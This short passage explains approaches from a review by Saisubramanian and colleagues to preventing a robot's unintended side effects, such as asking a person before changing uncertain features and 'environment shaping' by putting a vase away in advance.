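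In another approach from Saisubramanian and colleagues' review, the robot treats every feature it is unsure about as off limits and asks a person before changing one. The robot could then ask whether it may move the vase, but only if its model includes the vase. If the model doesn't, the person can change the room instead, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. Putting the vase in a cupboard before the robot starts work protects the vase even if every weight map omits it, but someone still has to think of doing so.
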